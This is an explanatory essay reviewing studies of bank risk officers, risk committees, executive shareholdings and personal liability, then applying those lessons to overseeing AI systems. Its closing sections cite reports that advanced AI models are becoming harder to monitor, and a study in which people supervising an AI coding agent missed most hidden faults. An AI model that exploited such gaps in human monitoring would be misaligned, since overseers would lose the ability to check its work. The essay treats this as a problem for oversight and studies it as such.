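Banks have long employed people to judge risks that others take, so they offer the best record of what a separate overseer achieves. JPMorgan had a chief risk officer (CRO) and still suffered the London Whale losses. Silicon Valley Bank, with $212 billion in assets, had none for much of 2022, according to Banking Dive, and later suffered a run after rising interest rates reduced the value of its investments. Neither case shows whether a CRO lowers risk, because nobody knows how either bank would have done with the opposite arrangement. Several studies have compared larger numbers of banks, but their results conflict.

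Most of these studies infer risk from a bank's share price. Volatility is how much the daily return on the shares varies. Tail risk, the risk of rare but very large losses, is usually measured as the average loss on the worst 5% of trading days, about twelve days a year. For a typical larger US bank between 2005 and 2015, that average was 3.6%.

A good risk officer won't necessarily lower either number, because a bank that trusts its controls may sensibly take more risk. Some studies therefore also use the Sharpe ratio, which is a share's return above that of a safe investment, divided by the share's volatility. A bank that takes risks without adequate reward has a low Sharpe ratio.

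### Banks that gave risk managers more power

The best-known evidence in favour of risk officers comes from Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. They used annual reports and shareholder documents to score the strength of risk management at the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets. In the version published in 2013, the score combined six measures. Four were whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether she was a senior executive, whether she was among the five best-paid executives, and how her pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were how much banking experience the directors overseeing risk had and how often their committee met.

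In 2007 and 2008, banks that had a high score in 2006 held fewer risky mortgage securities, traded fewer derivatives, and had a smaller share of bad loans. Ellul and Yerramilli also followed the banks from 2000 to 2008. When a bank's score rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk in the following year was 0.62 standard deviations lower, and its volatility fell by a similar amount. Banks with higher scores also had higher Sharpe ratios, so the extra caution didn't seem to reduce shareholders' returns relative to the risk they took.

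Because this second analysis compares each bank with itself in other years, a permanently cautious culture can't explain the result, though a change in culture could. For example, a new chief executive who dislikes risk may promote the risk officer and sell the mortgage securities in the same year. The promotion would then appear to have lowered the bank's risk, even if she had already decided to sell. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to solve this problem by using each bank's history from three or more years earlier to predict its current score, and the result held. That method works only if the older history affects present risk solely through the current score, which is hard to be sure of.

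The index also combines its measures into one score, so it can't show whether rank, pay or an active committee accounts for any reduction in risk. And it measures a risk officer's power better than her independence, because it counts high pay as a sign of standing in the bank, whatever the pay depends on. A CRO with a large bonus tied to trading profits would score as well as one with a large fixed salary.

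### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, looked at the reporting line separately. They recorded how US banks organised risk management in 2006 and measured the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008.

The 372 banks in the full sample lost 38% of their share value on average. The CRO sat on the executive board at 49 of them, and about 8% had a committee devoted to risk. Neither arrangement made a detectable difference to returns. This counts against the idea that giving the CRO a high rank is enough.

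Who the CRO reported to seemed to matter a great deal. Among 85 mostly larger banks that disclosed more detail, returns were about 24 percentage points higher than at otherwise similar banks when the CRO reported to the board, and about 28 points lower when the CRO reported to the chief executive. Aebi and colleagues suggest that because chief executives want growth, a risk officer who answers to one may struggle to get her warnings heard.

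But only seven of the 85 banks had a CRO who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. The average bank in this group lost 26%, which is about as large as the estimated effects, and it is hard to believe that a reporting line made that much difference. One or two unusual banks among the thirteen could have produced much of the result. The banks also chose their own reporting lines, and Aebi and colleagues say they had no valid way to correct for this statistically.

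The study also measured shareholders' returns during a crash rather than risk. Aebi and colleagues warn that a stronger risk officer may cost a bank some profit in normal years. A study that starts in July 2007 would miss that cost.

Among the 85 banks, having a risk committee was associated with worse returns if the committee seldom met and better returns if it met often. According to the main estimate, a committee had to meet about seven times a year before a bank did better than one with no committee, while the average committee met about four times. The sample is too small to give the exact figure much weight, but the pattern fits the history of JPMorgan's chief investment office, whose risk committee seldom met.

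### Risk officers who brought in more risk

In the early 2000s, new American laws and regulations encouraged banks to control their risks, and many responded by appointing a chief risk officer. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) found that these banks' holdings of new and complex derivatives then rose sharply, almost the opposite of what banks and regulators had hoped for.

The study covered the 157 largest US banks between 1995 and 2010, according to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked. Banks with a chief risk officer (CRO) were substantially more likely to make heavy use of the riskiest kinds of derivatives, such as credit derivatives and swaps that banks arrange privately with each other. They were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer. Growth alone is unlikely to explain this difference, because a growing bank would probably have bought more of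 both kinds.

Pernell and colleagues propose two mechanisms. The first is that the new officers did not have the aims regulators expected. Risk managers had gained influence during the banking troubles of the 1980s and lost it in the boom of the 1990s, when few people worried about disaster. To show their worth, they began presenting themselves as experts who could raise profits. Their goal became the highest risk-adjusted return, meaning the most profit for a given amount of measured risk.

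This can increase danger. In a hypothetical case, a bank limits itself to 100 units of measured risk and is using 80. A risk officer who wants to prevent disaster sees the other 20 as a margin for error, but one who wants the highest risk-adjusted return sees them as wasted capacity. She may recommend derivatives that reduce the measured risk of the existing loans to 60, and the bank can then make new loans until it reaches 100. If her model missed a risk, such as the other party to the derivatives failing to pay, the bank has no margin left. The American Sociological Association quotes Pernell as saying that the officers thought such a margin did nothing for shareholders.

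The second mechanism is moral licensing, psychologists' term for people's tendency to behave less well after doing something good, as if they had earned the right. Pernell and colleagues extend the idea to organisations. By appointing a CRO, a bank shows that it takes risk seriously, and managers on the trading desks then feel less need to police themselves. This could happen even if the officer were cautious and competent.

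An increase in derivatives after an officer's appointment is consistent with either mechanism, but the two call for different remedies. If the officer's aims are the problem, the bank should change what it asks of her and what it rewards. If licensing is the problem, a more cautious officer would help less, and the bank would do better to keep the trading managers responsible for their own losses.

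A third possible explanation is that banks appointed CROs because they already planned to expand in derivatives and wanted someone who understood them. Holding more derivatives also doesn't necessarily lead to losses, since banks use some of them to protect themselves. And many Canadian banks appointed CROs before the crisis but had far less trouble with derivatives. Pernell wonders whether their CROs had different aims or whether chief executives and large investors there kept better control.

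The study's finding on derivatives conflicts directly with that of Ellul and Yerramilli, who found that banks with stronger risk management traded fewer derivatives. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much power and support the risk function had, while this study tested whether having a chief risk officer made a difference.

### Banks that had no choice

In all these studies, the banks chose whether to have a risk officer. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 American law that tightened financial regulation after the crisis, removed that choice for some of them. The act and its implementing rules required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a CRO as well. Banks had until 2015 to comply.

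Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, used these rules to study 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. Their first method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in risk at large banks that already had a committee or a CRO when the law passed with the change at those that had to add one. If adding one lowered risk, risk should have fallen further at the banks that had to do so. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead because the crisis ended at about the same time and risk fell everywhere.

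| Large banks | Number | Average volatility before | Average volatility after | Fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already had a risk committee | 38 | 2.9% | 1.6% | 1.3 |
| Had to add a risk committee | 14 | 2.6% | 1.7% | 0.9 |
| Already had a CRO | 19 | 3.2% | 1.7% | 1.5 |
| Had to add a CRO | 4 | 2.5% | 1.3% | 1.2 |

Volatility fell slightly less at the banks that had to change, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. After adjusting for banks' size, profits and other features, Balasubramanyan and colleagues still found no effect from risk committees. The adjusted estimate for CROs was an increase in volatility equal to 23% of the typical bank's level.

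That increase disappears when 2008 and 2009 are left out. Banks that already had a CRO had suffered larger swings in the crisis, so their swings had more room to shrink afterwards, which probably made the other group look worse by comparison. This also casts doubt on the method's assumption that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the law.

The second method, regression discontinuity, compares banks on either side of the legal threshold. A bank with $11 billion in assets is much like one with $9 billion, except that the law requires the larger bank to have a committee. If committees lower risk, risk should drop suddenly at $10 billion. Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared banks with between $3 billion and $17 billion in assets and found no such drop. They couldn't use this method for CROs, because only three suitable banks were near the $50 billion threshold.

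On average, banks used the word "risk" nearly twice as often in their documents for shareholders in 2015 as in 2005, but the increase was no greater at banks that had to add a committee or a chief risk officer.

The published version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), reached the same conclusion, which the researchers summarise in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023). They extended the data to 2018, used five measures of risk, and ran the analysis in 120 ways. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of the results, significantly higher in 14%, and not detectably different in the other 83%. By the usual standard, chance alone would produce about 2.5% in each direction. So the share showing lower risk is about what one would expect if the posts did nothing, and the share showing higher risk is somewhat larger than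 that. But the 120 results overlap heavily, so they shouldn't count as 120 separate tests.

This is the best evidence on what happens when a law forces a bank to create these posts, but it is much weaker evidence that risk officers in general achieve nothing. The finding about committees depends largely on 14 banks and the one about CROs on four, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also say they can't tell whether a bank that freely chooses a committee becomes safer. They suggest that the posts may have led some banks to take less risk and others to take more, leaving the average unchanged. Or banks may have filled the posts without giving them any power.

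### Committees that banks chose for themselves

Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, compare banks that wanted a risk committee with banks that were required to have one. They argue that a committee is useful to some banks and a burden to others. A small bank that makes ordinary loans can follow its risks through its accounts, which the audit committee already checks. A large bank that trades derivatives relies on forecasts of future losses, for which there is no standard rulebook, and someone on the board has to find out whether those forecasts are reliable.

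Before the crisis, large and complex banks and those with thin financial cushions were more likely to have a risk committee. But among the 61 banks in the study with more than $10 billion in assets in 2006, the 24 with a committee came through the crisis with no less risk and no better results than the others.

Over the longer period from 2003 to 2018, Stulz and colleagues also found no reduction in risk at banks that set up a committee in 2010 or later, a step they treat as a response to the law. Banks that set one up before 2010 had lower tail risk afterwards but higher volatility.

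The benefits were clearer when committee members had expertise. Stulz and colleagues counted members as experts if they had served on another company's risk committee, had been a chief financial officer or treasurer elsewhere, or held a business degree or a master's in finance. Among committees that banks had set up voluntarily, going from no experts to half was associated with a fall in bad loans equal to 0.25% of the bank's assets, which is half the 2006 average of 0.5% for banks with committees. Banks with more experts on these voluntary committees also had higher Sharpe ratios.

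Expertise had no such effect in the committees that banks set up after the law. At those banks, it was associated with higher loan losses and profits, which suggests that they took more risk. Boards that choose to recruit experts early may differ from others in ways the data don't show. In an older study cited by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, Hines and Peters examined financial firms that formed committees voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 and concluded that the effect was largely symbolic.

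To learn what the committees do, Stulz and colleagues interviewed the chairs at 14 banks and five other financial firms in 2017, for more than two hours on average. The chairs described active committees. They dealt mainly with the CRO, usually both in person and by phone, and none described a chief executive who tried to prevent this. One chair said that bad surprises reach the committee earlier as the relationship improves. A direct line to the board might plausibly help in this way, because the chief executive can't filter the news.

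The committees spent about half their meeting time on regulatory matters, and many chairs found that this left less time for other risks. Even so, none of them wanted to hand the job back to the audit committee.

Stulz and colleagues conclude that the committees do not simply approve whatever management proposes. The interviews support this, but the chairs were describing their own work, and those who agreed to talk may run better committees than those who declined. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5, the chairs rated how often they disagreed with management about risk policy at 1.7 on average. Managers may bring sensible proposals because they expect hard questions, or the questions may not be very hard. In an earlier version of the study, Williamson disclosed that he chaired a bank's board, and Stulz disclosed that he consulted for financial institutions.

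### A say in each loan

Loan studies give more direct evidence about the decisions that make a bank risky than share prices or committee records do. Ellul and Yerramilli cite work by Keys and colleagues on American mortgage lenders, which measured a risk manager's power by her share of the total pay of the five best-paid executives. Lenders with more powerful risk managers had fewer defaults on the mortgages they made. As with the index, the explanation may be that careful lenders paid their risk managers more.

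Tobias Berg's *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (2015) addresses this problem by studying a single European bank. Loan officers could approve safer-looking mortgage applications themselves but needed a risk manager's approval for riskier ones. Berg compared applications near the cutoff, where borrowers on either side looked similar, and found that a risk manager's involvement reduced defaults. The same method showed no benefit from risk committees at the $10 billion threshold.

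Review by a risk manager could reduce defaults in two ways. The risk manager may turn down bad loans that the loan officer would have made, or the loan officer may prepare cases more carefully because he expects a challenge. Moral licensing would increase defaults, but at the bank Berg studied, any such effect was evidently smaller than the benefit of review.

One bank's mortgages are a narrow basis for a general rule. Mortgages are also fairly standard, and a risk manager who handles many of them gets plenty of practice. Decisions about whether to enter a new market are rare, so nobody can compare one with hundreds of similar ones.

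### Title or power

These results fit together reasonably well if a CRO without much power does little to lower risk. *Risk Management at Crunch Time* found that CROs at different banks interpreted the job differently. Some tried to be influential advisers on important decisions, while others built formal controls into the way the bank measured performance. A study that measures only whether a bank has a CRO groups them all together, along with any appointed to please the regulator. Also measuring rank, pay, an active committee or a direct line to the board helps identify the officers whom a bank is more likely to listen to. A required approval on each loan gives more power still, because the business can't make the loan without it.

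Researchers have tested some parts of this explanation much better than others. The evidence that a legal requirement alone does little is fairly good for committees and thin for CROs. There is good evidence that giving risk officers a say in individual decisions reduces losses, but only for mortgages at one bank. The evidence for rank and pay is only a correlation, from an index that combines them with other measures. When Aebi and colleagues looked at a seat on the executive board by itself, they found no effect. The evidence that reporting to the board helps is promising but weak, and comes from only thirteen banks.

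Nobody has tested the explanation as a whole, so it is still conjecture that differences in risk officers' power account for the disagreement between the studies. A test would compare banks whose risk officers have the same title but different powers, in cases where the banks did not choose those powers. Differences in the studies' dates, definitions and measures of risk could also account for some of the disagreement. Ellul and Yerramilli, for instance, counted chief credit officers and chief compliance officers with bank-wide responsibility as CROs, so every bank in their sample had one by 2008. Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted only executives with "risk" in their title.

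The Dodd-Frank rules also required the CRO to report directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee. Banks that complied therefore gave their new officers a line to the board, but there is still no sign that risk fell. This is a reason for caution about relying on reporting lines, but it doesn't prove they are ineffective, because the evidence comes from only four banks and the researchers couldn't check how the reporting worked in practice.

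Another possible explanation is that cautious banks choose strong risk officers and would have been cautious without them. Most of the favourable results come from banks that chose their own risk oversight, and the studies of banks that had no choice found no benefit. Berg's study is the main exception, because the bank's rule decided which applications a risk manager saw. It is therefore the best evidence that an overseer can reduce losses herself, but it concerns a power that most of the other studies did not measure.

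The studies also provide very little information about the risk officer's own stake in the bank's profit. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much she earned, and Aebi and colleagues recorded whom she reported to, but neither study measured how much her pay rose with the bank's earnings. An officer with a high rank, close access to the board and a bonus that depends on trading revenue would look strong in this research, even though she would have the conflict of interest that her post exists to avoid.

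## Whether personal losses keep an owner careful

Researchers know much more about chief executives' personal stakes than about risk officers', because listed American companies must publish their top executives' pay and shareholdings. Those figures, along with some much older records from New England, help test the claim that the person with the most to lose will be the most careful overseer.

The claim that personal losses keep an owner careful can refer to different kinds of loss. If the company fails, a founder loses the value of her shares but no more, while her potential gains are unlimited. If she is also personally liable, a court or regulator can take her savings or her house. Whether or not she is liable, she may also lose her reputation, and with it her next job, but only if outsiders find out what went wrong and blame her.

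### Chief executives with large shareholdings

At the end of 2006, the median chief executive at 95 mostly large American banks held $35.6 million in shares and options in his own bank, about eight times his annual pay. If a large stake makes people careful, the banks whose chief executives had the most at stake should have done best in the crash that followed.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, found no sign that banks had higher share returns from July 2007 to December 2008 when their chief executives had more to lose. They measured a chief executive's stake by how many dollars the executive gained when the share price rose by 1%. Banks where this stake was one standard deviation larger had returns 9.6 percentage points lower. After adjusting for other features of the banks, they found no detectable link between returns and cash bonuses or options,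 which many people blamed for the crisis.

The chief executives don't seem to have expected the crash. More than three-quarters reported selling none of their shares, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found none who had bought protection against a fall in the price. The average loss on shares was $31.5 million, though the median was only $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that these chief executives took risks they believed were good for shareholders and for themselves, but that turned out badly.

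This evidence does not show that large stakes caused the losses. A bank that profited from risky lending before 2007 would have had a higher share price, which made its chief executive's shares worth more, so the lending could explain both the large stakes and the later losses. Fahlenbrach and Stulz adjusted for each bank's size and its returns in 2006, but that may not fully rule out this explanation. When they measured the stake as a percentage of the bank instead of in dollars, they found no clear link with returns.

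Researchers also dispute how much the chief executives lost overall. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) contrast Fahlenbrach and Stulz's study with research concluding that pay may well have encouraged excessive risk at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008. Richard Fuld held $911.5 million of Lehman shares and options at the end of 2006, and James Cayne held more than $1 billion at Bear Stearns. But executives had also received large sums from bonuses and share sales during the boom. An executive who took out $50 million in good years and then lost $30 million in the crash would still have come out ahead. Fahlenbrach and Stulz looked at incentives just before the crisis, so their loss figures leave out the earlier gains.

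Neither side of that dispute focuses mainly on people outside the bank. Fahlenbrach and Stulz come closest by comparing the 54 banks in their sample that took money from the government's rescue fund with those that didn't. On average, the chief executives of both groups had had similar incentives. Rescue money is a rough measure of the cost to the public, since sound banks took it too, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that shareholdings protected taxpayers.

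### Bankers who could lose their wives' property

A change in American marriage law created something closer to an experiment on personal liability. Traditionally, much of the property a wife brought to a marriage became her husband's, so his creditors could take it. In the nineteenth century, states passed laws that protected it. A banker who married after such a law could therefore lose less if his bank failed than one in the same job who had married before it.

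In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after a law reduced their personal liability borrowed more relative to their capital, and more of their lending was risky or fraudulent. When a depression set in from 1873 to 1878, their capital and deposits both fell further than those of other banks. The effects were largest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most.

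Bankers who married later were probably younger, and younger men may take more risks. But age alone doesn't easily explain why the size of the reduction in liability mattered. The study also has an important advantage over the research on shareholdings, because a banker's choice of wedding date had little to do with how he planned to lend, whereas banks choose how to pay their chief executives.

In New England, the managers who delayed recognising losses were those with less liability. This finding runs against the common and plausible worry that people who face heavy personal losses will hide bad news for as long as they can.

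*For Richer, for Poorer* covers small banks in a single region, but evidence from the Great Depression is similar. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (2021) concludes that exposing shareholders to more of the losses can reduce bank failures, and that neither local conditions nor the kinds of bank involved explain the result.

These findings are compatible with those of Fahlenbrach and Stulz because shares and liability change an owner's position in different ways. Suppose a bank has $10 million of shareholders' money and can make a batch of loans that is equally likely to gain $12 million or lose $20 million. On average, the loans lose $4 million. But the shareholders can lose only their $10 million, and depositors or the government bear the rest, so the shareholders gain $1 million on average.

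A chief executive who owns 1% of the bank expects to gain $10,000 from these loans, and one who owns half expects to gain $500,000. Giving her more shares strengthens her reason to make the loans, unless she is so afraid of losing her fortune that she turns down a bet that favors her. If shareholders were personally liable for up to another $10 million, they would bear the whole loss and expect to lose $4 million. American law once made many bank shareholders liable in this way.

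The evidence supports the claim that owners are more careful when they can lose property outside the company much better than the claim that large shareholdings make them careful. Bankers who could lose property outside the bank ran safer banks, while large shareholdings did not protect banks in the crisis. In the stopping model, extra shares give an owner more of both the company's profit and its losses, so her decision changes little, whereas liability increases only her losses.

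### Chief executives who chair the board

One of a board's main jobs is to supervise the chief executive, so a chief executive who also chairs the board comes close to overseeing herself. Supporters of combining the two posts say it lets a company act quickly and makes clear who is in charge. After the London Whale losses, some investors tried to split the posts at JPMorgan.

*CEO chairman controversy* (Gontarek and Belghitar, 2020) studied 140 large American bank holding companies from 2012 to 2017. At about half of them, one person was both chief executive and chair. The banks that combined the posts had a bad-loan rate 0.18 percentage points higher than comparable banks with a separate chair, against an average of 0.87%. They also held more capital, which would help them absorb losses.

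A risky bank might choose to combine the posts, in which case the risk would explain the arrangement. To deal with this, Gontarek and Belghitar used chief executives' ages to predict which of them would also be chair. The estimated effect then rose to 0.95 percentage points, which is more than the average bank's entire bad-loan rate. It is hard to believe that one job title matters so much. Older chief executives may also lend differently for reasons unrelated to whether they are chair.

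Combining the posts made no detectable difference to bad loans at the banks that American regulators watched most closely, 80% of which had combined them. The study included far fewer of these banks than others, so it could have missed a small effect, but regulators may also have done the checking that the board did not.

In this study, banks whose chief executives held larger stakes had fewer bad loans, but only among the less closely supervised banks. This conflicts with the results from the crisis less than it seems to. There was no crash between 2012 and 2017, so loans that would fail only in a crash still looked good. A bank with few bad loans has a higher share price, which makes its chief executive's stake more valuable. Gontarek and Belghitar also report lower tail risk where the stake was larger, but their definition should give positive figures and the average they report is negative,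 so it is unclear whether a higher figure means more risk or less.

European studies, by contrast, link combining the posts of chief executive and chair with less risk-taking. *The impact of board characteristics and CEO power on banks' risk-taking* (Fernandes, Farinha and colleagues, 2021) found that among 72 listed banks, those whose chief executive was also chair had less volatile shares during the crisis of 2007 and 2008, but found no difference in 2006. *CEO power and risk taking* (Sghaier and Hamza, 2024) examined 214 takeovers by banks in the European Union from 2010 to 2022, and found that chief executives who were also chair, or who owned a lot of shares, took less risk. *CEO power and bank risk-taking* (2026) reports much the same for listed banks in Vietnam.

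Fernandes and colleagues offer an explanation based on careers and reputation. An investor can spread her money over many banks, but a chief executive has one job, one professional reputation and much of her wealth tied to a single bank. She may want less risk than the shareholders do, and if she is powerful, she can get her way. But career concerns can also encourage risk. Fahlenbrach and Stulz point out that chief executives in a boom may have feared losing their jobs if their banks didn't grow as fast as the market expected.

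Few European banks combine the posts, so the ones that do may be unusual. But the disagreement may also be real. *The effect of CEO power on bank risk* (2019) found that American banks were more likely to take risks if they had both a powerful chief executive and a relatively poor balance sheet. Limited liability would lead one to expect this, since the shareholders of a nearly insolvent bank have little left to lose but still keep the winnings if a gamble succeeds. Power probably lets a chief executive do more of what she already wants, which depends partly on how the bank is doing. An AI founder with plenty of cash might therefore be careful for years, then become much less careful when the money is about to run out.

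Appointing a separate chair does not guarantee a check on the chief executive either. Fernandes and colleagues found more risk during the crisis at banks whose chair was a former chief executive, although these banks had taken less risk in 2006. A former chief executive may be reluctant to overturn a strategy she set.

### The Senior Managers regime

The United Kingdom makes executives in finance personally answerable without relying on their shares. Under the Senior Managers regime, which started with banks in 2016 and now covers most of the industry, each senior manager must by law have a written statement of her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can fine her or ban her from such work, but it must prove she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also forbids firms to insure anyone against its fines,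 so the penalties are close to those Warren Buffett wanted for chief executives.

In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer a little over £80,000. He had not made sure that a supplier was ready before the bank moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many of them then had trouble using their accounts.

When the same authority surveyed firms for its 2020 review of the regime, most thought the regime had improved people's behaviour. This is weak evidence, because firms have a reason to speak well of a regime to the body that enforces it. A survey also can't show how managers would have behaved without the regime. A better evaluation would compare customer harm or losses in firms that came under the regime at different times.

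Unlike the New England bankers, a manager under this regime is liable only if she was careless. If she took reasonable steps, she owes nothing, even if the harm is enormous. This is fairer to her, but it gives her a reason to spend time on records that will look good in an investigation. And because "reasonable" depends on what others in her position would do, she has little reason to be more careful than the rest of the industry.

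AI makes it harder to say which steps are reasonable. David Geale, an executive director of the FCA, testified at a Treasury Committee hearing on AI in finance (*Oral evidence*, 2025). The committee's later report quotes him as saying that individuals are "on the hook" for harm that AI causes to consumers, according to *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026), an article by the software company Aveni.

The Treasury Committee's report, published in January 2026, criticised the authorities for doing too little about AI. It asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year what level of assurance the regulator expects from senior managers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*. *AI in financial services*, by the law firm RPC, describes the committee's concern that managers may struggle to show that they understand and control a system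 whose decisions nobody can explain. This difficulty may be discouraging some uses of AI, and it could hold back good systems as well as bad ones.

The FCA has so far preferred to keep the regime and explain it better. In April 2026 it reduced some of the regime's administrative burden but kept individual accountability, according to Katten Muchin Rosenman's *Streamlining senior manager accountability*. In July it published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), a review led by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. The review describes a future in which AI systems start transactions and carry out decisions within agreed limits, but it found that the regulatory framework "remains sound", as quoted in Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026). A&O Shearman expects the FCA to clarify how the regime applies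 to autonomous AI and to publish examples of good and poor practice, according to its *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026).

The regime determines who is accountable for an AI system, but it doesn't make that person independent. A founder who runs a small lending company can be the senior manager responsible for the AI model that produces all of its income. The regime puts her own money and her right to work in the industry at risk, in addition to her shares.

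### How much of the harm reaches the owner

Outside finance, the owner of an AI company usually has much less to fear. People harmed by the product normally claim against the company, and limited liability protects her other property except in special cases, such as when she personally did something wrongful or guaranteed the company's debts.

Many people who are harmed never make a claim either. Someone rejected by a faulty hiring tool may not know that the employer used AI, and proving that the tool's maker was careless is expensive. For products sold from 9 December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. People can therefore claim for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving carelessness. But the directive doesn't cover a lost job or a refused loan, which are the typical harms of many high-risk systems.

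Insurance then reduces what the company pays. The proportions vary too much for a single figure to be meaningful, but an invented example shows how the reductions combine. A founder owns 60% of a company whose AI tool earns a profit of $200,000. If the tool is faulty, it does $10 million of harm. Victims can prove claims for $4 million, of which an insurer pays $3 million and the company pays $1 million. The founder's share of the company's loss is $600,000, or 6% of the harm.

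Given everyone's gains and losses, the tool should stop once the chance of a fault exceeds 2%, but the founder gains by keeping it running until the chance reaches 20%. The table shows how different changes would affect her, assuming the company can pay its share and the price of insurance stays the same.

| Change | Founder's loss if the tool is faulty | She gains by stopping above |
|---|---|---|
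| None | $0.6 million | 20% |
| She buys out the other investors | $1 million | 20% |
| The insurer pays only half of proven claims | $1.2 million | 10% |
| She must also pay a personal fine of $1 million | $1.6 million | 7.5% |
| Victims can recover all their losses, and the insurer still pays $3 million | $4.2 million | 2.9% |

Owning the whole company makes no difference, because the founder's profit rises as much as her loss. The personal fine has a large effect for its size because it brings no extra profit with it. Making it easier for victims to claim compensation works best. This could mean requiring companies to tell people when AI has made a decision about them and to keep records that a court can examine.

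If the company is worth only $1 million, however, it would go bankrupt before it paid the larger claims, so the founder's threshold would stay at 20% in every case except the personal fine. Small AI companies are often in this position. A law could require them to carry insurance, which would at least pay the victims, or let victims claim against the owner's other property. The second remedy is closer to the one that worked in New England, but it would also discourage people from starting companies whose products are safe.

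Compulsory insurance can keep owners careful if the premium reflects the risk. If the insurer in the example could measure the chance of a fault and charged for it, the founder would pay for the insured claims in advance through the premium. She would then gain by stopping the tool when that chance was above 5%. Because an insurer pays the claims itself, it has a better reason to look for faults than an auditor whom the company pays for a good report. But it needs enough past claims to set a price, and there may be very few for new kinds of AI system.

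Heavier liability, like other penalties, does little to restrain an owner who is sincerely wrong about the risk. The bank chief executives who kept their shares through the crash had a strong reason to understand their risks accurately, but most of them still didn't. If the founder in the example thinks the chance of a fault is 1% when it is 10%, she will keep the tool running under every rule in the table. Somebody else has to examine the evidence and be able to stop her.

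## Whether lessons from banks apply to AI

Most of the evidence on risk officers, pay and liability comes from banks, where mistakes are usually discovered. A bank finds out which loans were bad when borrowers stop paying, but a company that sells an AI hiring tool may never find out which good applicants the tool rejected. A safeguard that works in a bank may therefore work less well for AI, or possibly better.

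### Who loses and who notices

When a borrower stops paying, the bank's accounts show the loss and its shareholders bear it first. But if a hiring tool wrongly rejects a qualified nurse, she loses a job and no loss appears in the accounts of the hospital or the tool's maker, because the hospital hires someone else and the maker keeps its fee.

There are exceptions for both banks and AI. Depositors and taxpayers can lose heavily when a bank fails, and some automated errors are obvious. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2020 the UK exams regulator used an algorithm to set school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Unlike a rejected job applicant, those students had a second result to compare with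 the algorithm's.

Hidden harm strengthens the case for an independent overseer, because an AI company can learn little about it from its own losses. It also makes the overseer's job harder, since someone who wrongly approves an AI system may never find out, whereas a risk manager who approves mortgages eventually learns which ones went bad. The personal liability that kept New England's bankers careful would also be a weaker deterrent when harm is hidden.

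Banks also have decades of records on defaults. Regulators use such records to help decide how much shareholder money banks must put behind risky loans, so a higher estimate of risk can cost a bank money even if its chief executive disagrees with it. AI companies face no general rule of this kind, so even if a safety team doubles its estimate of a model's risk, nothing changes unless somebody decides to act on it.

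Long records can mislead too. Before 2008, models based on years of rising house prices badly underestimated losses on American mortgages. But methods for judging AI risk are at a much earlier stage than those for judging bank risk. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and researchers know little about their limits. AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

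Testing before release can't make up for this, because an AI agent chooses its own steps and can take more sequences of actions than anyone could list in advance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes that people have to supervise agents while they run.

### Overseers who miss errors

People who check a machine's work tend to rely on it too much and discount evidence against it, even when they gain nothing from its success. This is called automation bias. In a 2023 study that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of experience.

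In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew the programming language Python to supervise an AI agent through six small tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden fault in the other two. The participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

They readily noticed the visible failures but missed 43 of the 71 hidden faults. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although some of the extra time probably went into repairs.

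The visible check served as a warning sign, rather like missed payments at a bank. Without that warning, participants had to suspect a problem for themselves, and they usually didn't. A visible failure also seemed to keep them alert only briefly. They found half of the hidden faults that came straight after one, but only one of the 11 that came after a correct task in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so that result is very uncertain, but it fits Kaplan and Mikes's observation that managers lose interest in risk during quiet periods.

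The researchers paid participants for their time, so none of them profited from approving the agent's code. They also had little to lose from a bad decision, which may have made them less careful than professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't, all of which tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Where studies did find bias among experts doing their usual work, it was much weaker. Experiments on volunteers may therefore exaggerate how often a professional overseer would miss an error.

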